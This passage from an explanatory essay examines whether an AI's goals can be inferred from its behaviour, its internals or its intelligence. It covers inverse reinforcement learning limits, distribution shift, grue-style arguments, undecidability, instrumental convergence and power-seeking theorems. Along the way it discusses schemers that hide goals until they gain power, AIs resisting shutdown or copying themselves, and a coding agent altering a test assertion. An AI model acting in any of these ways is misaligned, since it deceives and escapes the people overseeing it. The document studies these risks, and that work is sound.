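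So the theorem gives no reason to think that an AI's goals are harder to know in principle than a person's. In practice, though, assumptions that work for humans may fail for an AI. When a man hits his thumb with a hammer, anyone watching can tell he was aiming at the nail. Observers know much less about which mistakes a language model is prone to, so they may take a mistake for a preference.

Knowledge of training can replace some of the missing assumptions. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that score well, and there is no obvious reason for it to produce both a planner that seeks the worst outcome and reversed desires to match. The theorem also covers only the agent's behaviour and leaves out its internal computation, which might show whether it compares options at all. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few modest assumptions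 about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Even an observer who knows an AI's goals may be unable to tell from its past behaviour what it will do when its circumstances change. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it encounters later. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict after such a shift.

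The agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and it chooses the action with the highest average utility according to that model. The agent is assumed to be *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every action in its training environment are correct. The observer sees the agent's actions, the circumstances in which it takes them and the resulting utility, but not the world model.

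Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can prove that it will not take at least one of its options. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all its options but one. When there are only two options, the definitions are equivalent. When there are more, weak predictability can still be valuable, since the option the observer rules out may be the dangerous one.

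They illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims for as many recoveries as possible. A patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery.

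| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models give exactly the results seen in training, so watching the AI treat ordinary patients can't reveal which one it has. Their predictions are also the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. The AI has the same goal with either model, but its choice of treatment depends on which one it has. With model A, it values treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 0 at 0.2, so it will choose treatment 1. With model B,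 those values are 0.4 and 0.8, so it will choose treatment 0.

### When prediction is possible

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the observer's ignorance extends. The observer works out the worst case for one treatment by assuming that it would fail every patient nobody has seen in the new condition, while the other treatment would cure them all. Let *Z* be blood pressure, let *Y* be 1 if the patient recovers, and let P₀ and P₁ be the proportions of patients observed under treatments 0 and 1. In this example, the AI must believe that the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least

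P₁(*Z* = 1 and *Y* = 1) − P₀(*Z* = 1 and *Y* = 1) − P₀(*Z* = 0).

This comes to 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Because the number is negative, the AI might prefer treatment 0. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8, so the AI might prefer treatment 1 instead. The observer can't rule out either preference.

The result changes if the new condition was common in training. Suppose 90% of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1. Of everyone given treatment 1, 80% had this blood pressure and recovered, compared with 30% of everyone given treatment 0. The minimum advantage of treatment 1 is then 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4. This is positive, so the AI will choose treatment 1 whichever world model it has.

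The observer can generally predict the AI's choice when the new circumstances were already familiar and one option did much better than another in them. Watching the AI in several environments can also help, because fewer world models will fit everything it does. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something will change, but not how, can never rule out any option, however much behaviour they have seen.

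Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour even without a shift. Under one common definition of fairness, knowing whether an AI considers its treatment of someone fair requires knowing how the AI thinks that person would have fared as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing it is being perfectly fair.

These results depend on favourable assumptions about the AI, which Bellot and colleagues then relax. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment can be slightly wrong, the bounds in the medical example loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an AI that has acquired its own idea of a healthy patient. If its idea agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows recovery, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's idea of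 health relates to the official one, its past behaviour gives no information about which treatment it will choose.

In this example, the hospital can easily get round the problem by giving the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and seeing which treatment it picks. The theorem limits what people can infer about new situations from old ones, so it matters most for situations that nobody can simulate convincingly.

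### Motives and values in a dungeon

The theorems describe what an ideal observer could learn. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) measured how well real classifiers can recover an agent's goals and values when the right answers are known. They told Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, to play characters exploring a dungeon in a text-based game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems" from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The dungeon contained treasure to take or leave, and moral dilemmas such as an officer offering power in return for help with a corrupt scheme.

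Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify the characters from records of 10,338 games. The networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The networks recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits needed to specify a motivation and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify a belief system, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

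The likely reason is that different values often lead to the same action. A character might help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between opposing sides. Cruel and treacherous acts have fewer possible explanations, and the networks identified evil characters more accurately, averaging 43%. They were right about 59% of chaotic evil characters but only 23% of lawful neutral ones.

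An observer who knows that an agent wants treasure can predict that it will pick up a golden idol. The observer also needs to know about the agent's values to predict whether it would betray a companion for the idol.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to other AIs. The researchers supplied the goals, as in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, and the networks only had to tell four known motivations apart. The researchers also built the game to bring out these motivations, and kept only the games in which the character behaved consistently with its assigned profile.

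The labels for belief systems may be unreliable too. In one game, a chaotic evil character was offered a job helping a warden abuse prisoners, but reported the warden to the authorities. The scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character. Starace and Soule say such choices are common in their data and probably reflect Llama's safety training. If characters labelled evil often behave decently, a network's failure to classify them as evil may accurately reflect their behaviour.

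The networks also did badly when other models played the characters. Their accuracy fell to between 11% and 22% on belief systems, and to about 60% on motivations, where guessing would score 25%. For the largest model, Llama 3.3-70B, the network that identified belief systems labelled 99% of games lawful good. Starace and Soule did not test new networks trained on each model, which might have done better. But a developer who used one model's behaviour to build a monitor for another could get confident and badly mistaken reports about the second model's goals.

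### Grue, quus and a claimed proof

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan says he has proved that neither testing a language model nor examining its internal workings can reliably show what it has learned to do.

A Scientific American article compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie whenever that serves its goals. Until that moment, everything the model does is consistent with both rules. The date has now passed, but any later date would make the same point.

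The argument is based on two older puzzles. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

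In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke posed a similar puzzle about rules, drawn from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57. We expect the answer 125. But all their past answers also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, compares both puzzles to drawing a curve through data points. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points but differ beyond them.

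Arvan adds that the problem is especially severe for language models because they are so large and could encounter so many different situations. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these situations, and none has shown what a language model would do with power over humanity, because no model has ever had it. There are also far too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all. Arvan describes their number as uncountably large, but it is finite for any present model, which reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed list.

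The size of the fraction tested matters less than Arvan suggests. Physicists have tested gravity on a tiny fraction of the objects in the universe, and a doctor can learn about a patient from a few drops of blood. These samples are informative because there is good reason to think the rest is similar. For a language model, there is good reason to expect similar behaviour across most everyday requests, but much less reason to expect it if the model had power over humanity.

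### Gravity and other people

If Arvan's argument worked, it would apply to far more than AI. All the evidence that gravity holds is equally consistent with gravity holding until 2030 and then stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* places Goodman's riddle alongside René Descartes's worry that an evil demon might be causing all our experiences. Both are problems for knowledge in general. If we know that gravity will hold next year, then knowledge doesn't require evidence against every such alternative.

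Philosophers still disagree about why we are entitled to ignore these alternatives. Goodman thought we should prefer terms like "green" because people have long used them to make successful predictions. Dorst (2014) says in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that this answer has received surprisingly little attention. Scorzato (2025) argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* that we can solve the riddle if we define a theory's complexity together with what we can measure directly. *Not Enough There There* generalises the riddle and uses it to question whether evidence ever objectively favours one hypothesis over another. If it never does, that is as much a problem for physics as for the study of AI.

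A defender of Arvan's argument can reply that learned systems differ from nature. Physicists have found that laws without arbitrary exceptions work extremely well, but trained networks often behave differently in ways nobody planned when a detail changes. For example, GPT-4o's unequal valuations of human lives disappeared when the answer scale included a "no preference" option. It may therefore be reasonable to suspect that a language model's behaviour has exceptions that would be absurd in a law of physics.

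Arvan also argues that we should treat language models differently from gravity because they can reason strategically. If a model's goals conflict with ours, it may do best by hiding them until it can act on them safely.

This reply shows that evidence about an AI can mislead us in ways that evidence about gravity can't, but it doesn't restore the proof. People also reason strategically, and a treasurer who has been honest for twenty years may be waiting to steal until the account reaches ten million dollars. We still think we can get good evidence of a treasurer's honesty by looking at whether he has passed up earlier chances to steal, whether he has hidden debts, and how other treasurers have behaved when they had the chance.

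Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He thinks society can make AI behave acceptably only the way it does with humans, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But deterrence depends on knowing something about what the AI wants. A threat to shut down a system works only if the system wants to avoid being shut down and will keep wanting to. All the evidence that an AI responds to threats is equally consistent with its responding to them only until some later date. If such possibilities make safety tests untrustworthy, deterrence is untrustworthy too.

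### Lacking certainty and lacking evidence

Arvan is right that no amount of past behaviour gives certainty about the future. To conclude that we have no evidence about an AI's goals, he would need more than the existence of alternatives that fit. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model is honest, let *G* be the hypothesis that it is honest only until some later date, and let *E* be its honest behaviour so far. Bayes' rule gives

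P(*H* given *E*) / P(*G* given *E*) = [P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E* given *G*)] × [P(*H*) / P(*G*)].

The two hypotheses predict the behaviour equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and observing the behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities. If *H* was a thousand times as likely as *G* before the observation, it is still a thousand times as likely afterwards.

As with the counting argument about training, the number of alternatives matters less than their total probability, even when there are infinitely many. For instance, someone might give permanent honesty a probability of 99%, lying from tomorrow 0.5%, lying from the day after 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. The probabilities for all the dates add up to only 1%. Each honest day also eliminates one alternative, so the probability of permanent honesty slowly rises.

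The example shows only that honesty can be likely even when there are infinitely many alternatives. Someone would still have to justify starting at 99%, and current knowledge of training is too limited to support a figure like that for models in general.

Arvan's second rule combines a date with a condition about power. Training is unlikely to make a model start lying at midnight on a particular day, so we can reasonably ignore that possibility without testing it. A model that lies once it has power is a more serious possibility, since one of Carlsmith's schemers might behave this way. An observer can test for this, for example by letting a model believe it has escaped its developers' control. The evidence would be weaker if the model recognised the test, but a model that lied as soon as it seemed safe would have revealed that it behaves this way.

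## What can people predict about an agent more capable than they are?

Past behaviour can fit many goals, even if the observer reasons perfectly. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised a different difficulty in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He argued that people cannot foresee what will happen once there are minds more intelligent than their own. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their stories about future technology millions of years ahead, but more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". If Vinge is right, more evidence about such a mind would not help much, because the limit is the observer's own intelligence.

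### Predicting moves and predicting results

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof of a claim like Vinge's. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict its decisions.

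Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it, but this is true only of someone who predicts it by reasoning. A person who ran an exact copy of the system on another computer would learn its decisions without being any smarter. The proof also shows only that people cannot predict every decision. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when there is just one legal way out of check. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, but concludes that they cannot predict a smarter system's actions precisely and consistently.

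Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is about a system's actions, not its goals. He defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee what a system will do to reach its objectives "even if we know terminal goals of the system". The proof would hold even if everyone knew a superintelligence's goals, so it gives no reason to think those goals are unknowable.

Chess shows how different the two kinds of prediction are. A weak player can't reliably name a grandmaster's next move, because anyone who could do that would play like a grandmaster. But the weak player can predict that the grandmaster will beat an ordinary club member. The Elo system, which rates chess players, even gives a number for this. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

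1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue were in the same position, since they didn't know which move it would choose but knew that it would try to win. Contributors to Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, call this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more intelligent, an observer should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

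The observer must know the goal to be confident about the outcome. If the grandmaster is playing a child and has privately decided to let the child win, everyone who relies on the ratings will be wrong. The grandmaster's skill makes the error more certain, because a weaker player who tried to lose might win by accident. Greater ability therefore makes it more important to be right about what an agent wants.

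### Rice's theorem

Some arguments for unpredictability come from the theory of computation and don't depend on the observer being less intelligent. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to all *non-trivial* properties of a program's behaviour, meaning properties that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that, for any such property, no procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

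Suppose a company claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program will ever send the command "launch". Take any program *M* and write a new program that runs *M*, with *M*'s own commands blocked, and then sends "launch" if *M* stops. The checker could then tell whether *M* stops by checking the new program. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do for every *M*, so the company's claim is false.

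Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that people have already specified what they want by writing a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns true or false. Even then, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. They describe an AI that contains a copy of any proposed procedure and runs it on the AI's own code. If the result is that the AI will always satisfy the judge, the AI produces an output that the judge rejects. Otherwise, the AI always satisfies the judge, so the procedure is wrong in either case. Other researchers have used similar constructions to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will harm people or whether people could contain it.

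A particular AI might still be verifiable. A program that prints the number 4 and stops will never send "launch", as anyone who reads it can see. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but is right whenever it gives a definite answer. Engineers use such checkers on ordinary software, and they can write their programs so that the checker rarely answers "don't know". Yudkowsky's chip engineers likewise succeed because they choose designs they can verify.

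Rice's theorem is also not directly about goals, since it covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs share all of these properties, even if one compares possible outcomes and the other looks up its answers in a table. If a goal is an inner cause of behaviour, as realists think, the theorem doesn't cover the question of whether a program has a certain goal, though that question may be hard for other reasons.

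### Machines designed to halt

In their journal article *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues conclude from their result that developers should build AIs from parts and operations that provably have the desired property, rather than try to verify an arbitrary AI afterwards. People could build infinitely many AIs this way.

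They begin with an ordinary neural network, which always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps for each input. If an input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and someone could in principle run the network on each one and apply the judge to the output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible 60-token prompts, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

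An agent is a network run in a loop, and it may keep acting until the network outputs a stop signal. If nothing guarantees that signal, the agent might run forever, and the halting problem applies again. Melo and colleagues would therefore design the agent so that it must reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by adding a counter that eventually overrides the network. They would also limit the number of final states to about 32 so that specialists could study each one. They also propose giving a system that exceeds its allotted time a penalty larger than all the reward it could ever earn, and running the judge on every output and replacing any it rejects with a safe one prepared in advance.

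They acknowledge that halting makes the alignment question decidable but doesn't guarantee a good answer. They also say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. This difficulty is severe for an agent that acts in the world. To approve a command to a power station, the judge would have to predict the command's effects there, and a command that looks harmless in isolation might be part of a harmful plan.

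Many current agents already halt. Zhong and colleagues stopped theirs after a fixed number of turns, yet nobody could have verified those agents by trying every input. Such agents are hard to verify because there are too many cases to check, not because of undecidability, so a guarantee of halting does little to help. People would need a design whose behaviour they can reason about without checking each case.

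### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

People might be able to predict what a superintelligence will aim for even if they can't calculate everything it will do. Bostrom describes three ways to make such predictions.

Bostrom calls one *predictability through design competence*. If developers can give a system a stable goal they choose, then anyone who knows what the developers want can predict what the system will pursue, even before it exists. Higher intelligence helps because it gives the system more resources for pursuing that goal. In a comment on Vinge's essay that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that people could predict the future after a singularity by working out what the creators of the first superintelligence will value. But the experiments on training give little reason to assume that developers can reliably install the goal they choose.

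*Predictability through inheritance* applies to a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's motives even after engineers make it more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution, because copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives.

The remaining route, *predictability through convergent instrumental reasons*, requires no knowledge of the final goal. It relies on the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to take some of the same steps. Greater intelligence makes prediction easier here too, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. People without access to an AI's design or ancestry have only this route, so the answer to Vinge depends heavily on how much it lets them predict.

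### The AI that calculates pi

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has no desire to live, but it will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. Better reasoning would help it find faster methods, better technology would give it faster computers, and more matter and energy would let it build more of them. Bostrom calls aims like these *convergent* instrumental values, because an AI that wanted paperclips would have similar reasons to pursue them.

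A limited goal may not remove these incentives. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, then check it again. Each check increases its confidence less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for its time, it has reason to continue.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its final goals so that others can see it will keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own. Bostrom compares such an agent to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Rivals also make prediction harder, since they may already have taken the resources an agent would want. Yampolskiy writes, without such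 exceptions, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible.

Bostrom says that the convergent reasons, even where they apply, don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. An observer can expect the pi calculator to seek more computing power, but it might do so by a method no human has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

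### What randomly drawn desires would favour

The pi calculator is a persuasive example partly because Bostrom chose its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers what happens if nobody chooses the goal. He separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that certain things would be useful to an agent, and that the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

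Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. He accepts for the sake of argument that we can't infer anything about her desires from her intelligence, so he draws them at random from all possible desires. The draw gives each complete way the world could turn out a number for how much she wants it. These numbers are independent of one another, and they all have the same expected value, with each number's probabilities symmetric around it.

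Given these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, whatever they are. For example, she is as likely to prefer seizing a power station to dancing the Macarena as the reverse. When she has *n* acts to choose from, and can care about which one she performs as well as what it leads to, the probability that she picks any particular act is at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

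Gallow nevertheless finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, and it appears when there are at least three options and the numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let *P*(*W*) be the probability that an act leads to outcome *W*. The spread of the values that Sia might assign to the act is proportional to

√(Σ *P*(*W*)²),

where the sum covers all the outcomes. An act with a certain result scores 1, while one that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability scores about 0.71, because averaging a good outcome with a bad one gives something in between. A certain result is therefore more often the best option available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

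Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose *a*. She will keep them if she prefers either of the two results of keeping them to the result of changing them. If the values she assigns to the three results come from the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3.

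For a similar reason, Sia tends to make choices that lead to further choices. If she can take one of ten prizes today or wait for the other nine, there is only a one in ten chance that today's prize is the one she wants most. This is not a bias towards staying alive, because the option that leads to further choices can be the more dangerous one. Gallow describes a game in which she can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she survives. If she makes a plan in advance and sticks to it, then other things being equal, she is much more likely to begin by playing roulette than by choosing safety, because more plans begin that way.

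Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since an agent can't know what it will choose afterwards. He also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than some alternatives without making it likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

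Gallow's proofs follow from his assumptions, but Sia is unlike any agent that people expect to build. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips will usually want a thousand and one at least as much, but we could infer nothing about Sia's desire for the second outcome from her desire for the first. When an agent values similar outcomes similarly and wants as much of something as it can get, extra resources are useful in the way Bostrom describes. His thesis was about a "wide range" of goals, not a random sample of all possible goals. Gallow's result shows that the thesis needs some assumption about what goals are like, and doesn't follow merely from our not knowing an agent's goals.

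Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental reasons come from the goals an agent has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer failing to serve it. This seems right about what rationality requires. But we can still predict that an agent will try to keep its goal if, for example, it wants digits of pi today and can see that changing its goal tomorrow would mean fewer of them.

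### What the theorems about power leave unproved

Researchers have also tried to prove that AIs would tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), examines how much such proofs establish and distinguishes three claims, from weakest to strongest. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An agent can have a use for something without doing everything it can to get it. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness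 and the law.

The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published them in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest total reward that an agent can get starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) the reward for being in *s*, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The power of *s* is then

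Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities.

Turner and colleagues compare reward functions by rearranging a set of rewards among the states. They prove that if the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another, the first state has at least as much power under most rearrangements. A second theorem covers two actions that lead to separate regions the agent can't reach in any other way. If one region contains a copy of the other's possibilities, the action leading to that region is at least as likely to be optimal under most rearrangements.

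A small case shows what "most" means here. A very patient agent can let people switch it off, or it can enter a room and settle in any of three places. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a place in the room gets it in the other 18, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

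Thorstad objects that the theorems are not about disempowering humanity. Turner defines power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. Gallow makes the related point that if power just means being able to get what you want without sacrificing anything, then it is useful to have, but so is anything else that might help and requires no sacrifice.

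Thorstad argues that counting states is unreliable by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the room's possibilities, so the theorem now favours going there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling their AIs about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat it as another way of being switched off. In that case, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

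Thorstad also argues that a rearranged set of values may be one the agent could not easily have had. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an agent who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more rearrangements that favour crime. These rearrangements don't make it any more likely that Thorstad would have become a criminal, and counting arguments about training have the same weakness.

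An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can gain by using the region's resources elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from it. If the agent does care, every optimal plan still does so whenever the gain is greater than the most the agent could lose from changes to the region. Thorstad replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that people already knew an agent indifferent to them might treat them badly. The theorem gives no reason to expect that developers would build an agent that places little value on the region where humans live.

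Thorstad's own reasons for optimism are weaker than his criticisms. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the objection, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model can say the right thing in conversation and still misbehave in agentic tasks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the more modest point that wanting power to some extent isn't the same as wanting it enough to cause human extinction. A state, for example, can seek power without trying to obliterate its rivals, because it may also care at least a little about their people.

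### Predictions that survive ignorance of the goal

Some predictions about a more capable agent depend on how the world works and not on what the agent wants. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Arbital predicts, for example, that even the most intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Such predictions can be quite specific, but they are only as reliable as the science behind them. Arbital also notes that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people would do in the twentieth, and asks why we should be the first to have the true laws of the universe.

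People may also be able to recognise that an agent's methods are competent without knowing its goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. They could reasonably predict that the machine's builders would repair a broken cable, but not what the machine would do to a village in its way.

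Predicting whether an agent will seek survival, resources and power requires some knowledge of its goal, but not the goal's exact content. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The pi calculator has reason to hoard because its goal extends indefinitely into the future, has no upper limit and competes with nothing else it values. An investigator who established those facts about an AI could predict that it would prefer to keep running, without learning that its goal involved pi.

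Even with that prediction, people would know little about what the AI would do. It might copy itself to another computer, or persuade its operators to leave it on. It might also do such useful work that nobody wanted to switch it off, and it would then look just like an AI that wanted to be useful.

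## Can researchers read goals from inside a model?

If two AIs behave alike but have different goals, the difference lies in the computation that produces their behaviour, which developers can inspect. Unlike neuroscientists studying a living human brain, developers can record every number in a network while it runs, run it again from exactly the same state, and change one number to see what happens.

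Researchers can see every number inside a model, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. A network usually represents a concept as a pattern across many numbers, and each number is part of many patterns. Given enough time, someone could use the weights to work out a model's next word by hand and still have no idea what the model was trying to do. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation.

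### A log of beliefs and desires

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes what it would take to read a goal from a network. He starts from *propositional attitudes*, which are the attitudes people take toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, supposing it or thinking it 50% likely. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Much current research finds only which concepts are active in a network. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because an AI that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or want one to happen.

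Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would take the computational facts about an AI and list its attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record the reasons that connect these entries. Such a log could show whether the coding agent that reversed an assertion in a test wanted a passing result as an end in itself or as a way to satisfy its user.

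Thought logging is a version of Lewis's problem of working out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. Chalmers thinks the problem has become practical because developers have nearly all the computational facts about a model, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person. But developers still lack a theory of when an internal state is about one thing rather than another. Existing theories rely mainly on *information* (what the state correlates with) and *use* (what the state makes the system do). A pattern that appears whenever the network sees a cat carries information about cats. If strengthening the pattern makes the system look for cats, its use also suggests that it represents cats.

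To find goals, researchers need evidence about how a model uses its internal representations. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. But behaviour alone can't identify what the system wants, because a different desire combined with different beliefs can always explain the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann described. Internal evidence could help by identifying the beliefs separately.

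Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from dormant ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dormant. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. An investigator who records only a model's activations during ordinary work could therefore miss a goal that becomes active when a rare opportunity arises.

### From correlation to cause

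The probes that Arghal and colleagues used in their grid experiment show that the model's activations contain a map, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a white tile on one square instead of a black one, the network began to choose moves that suited the altered board.

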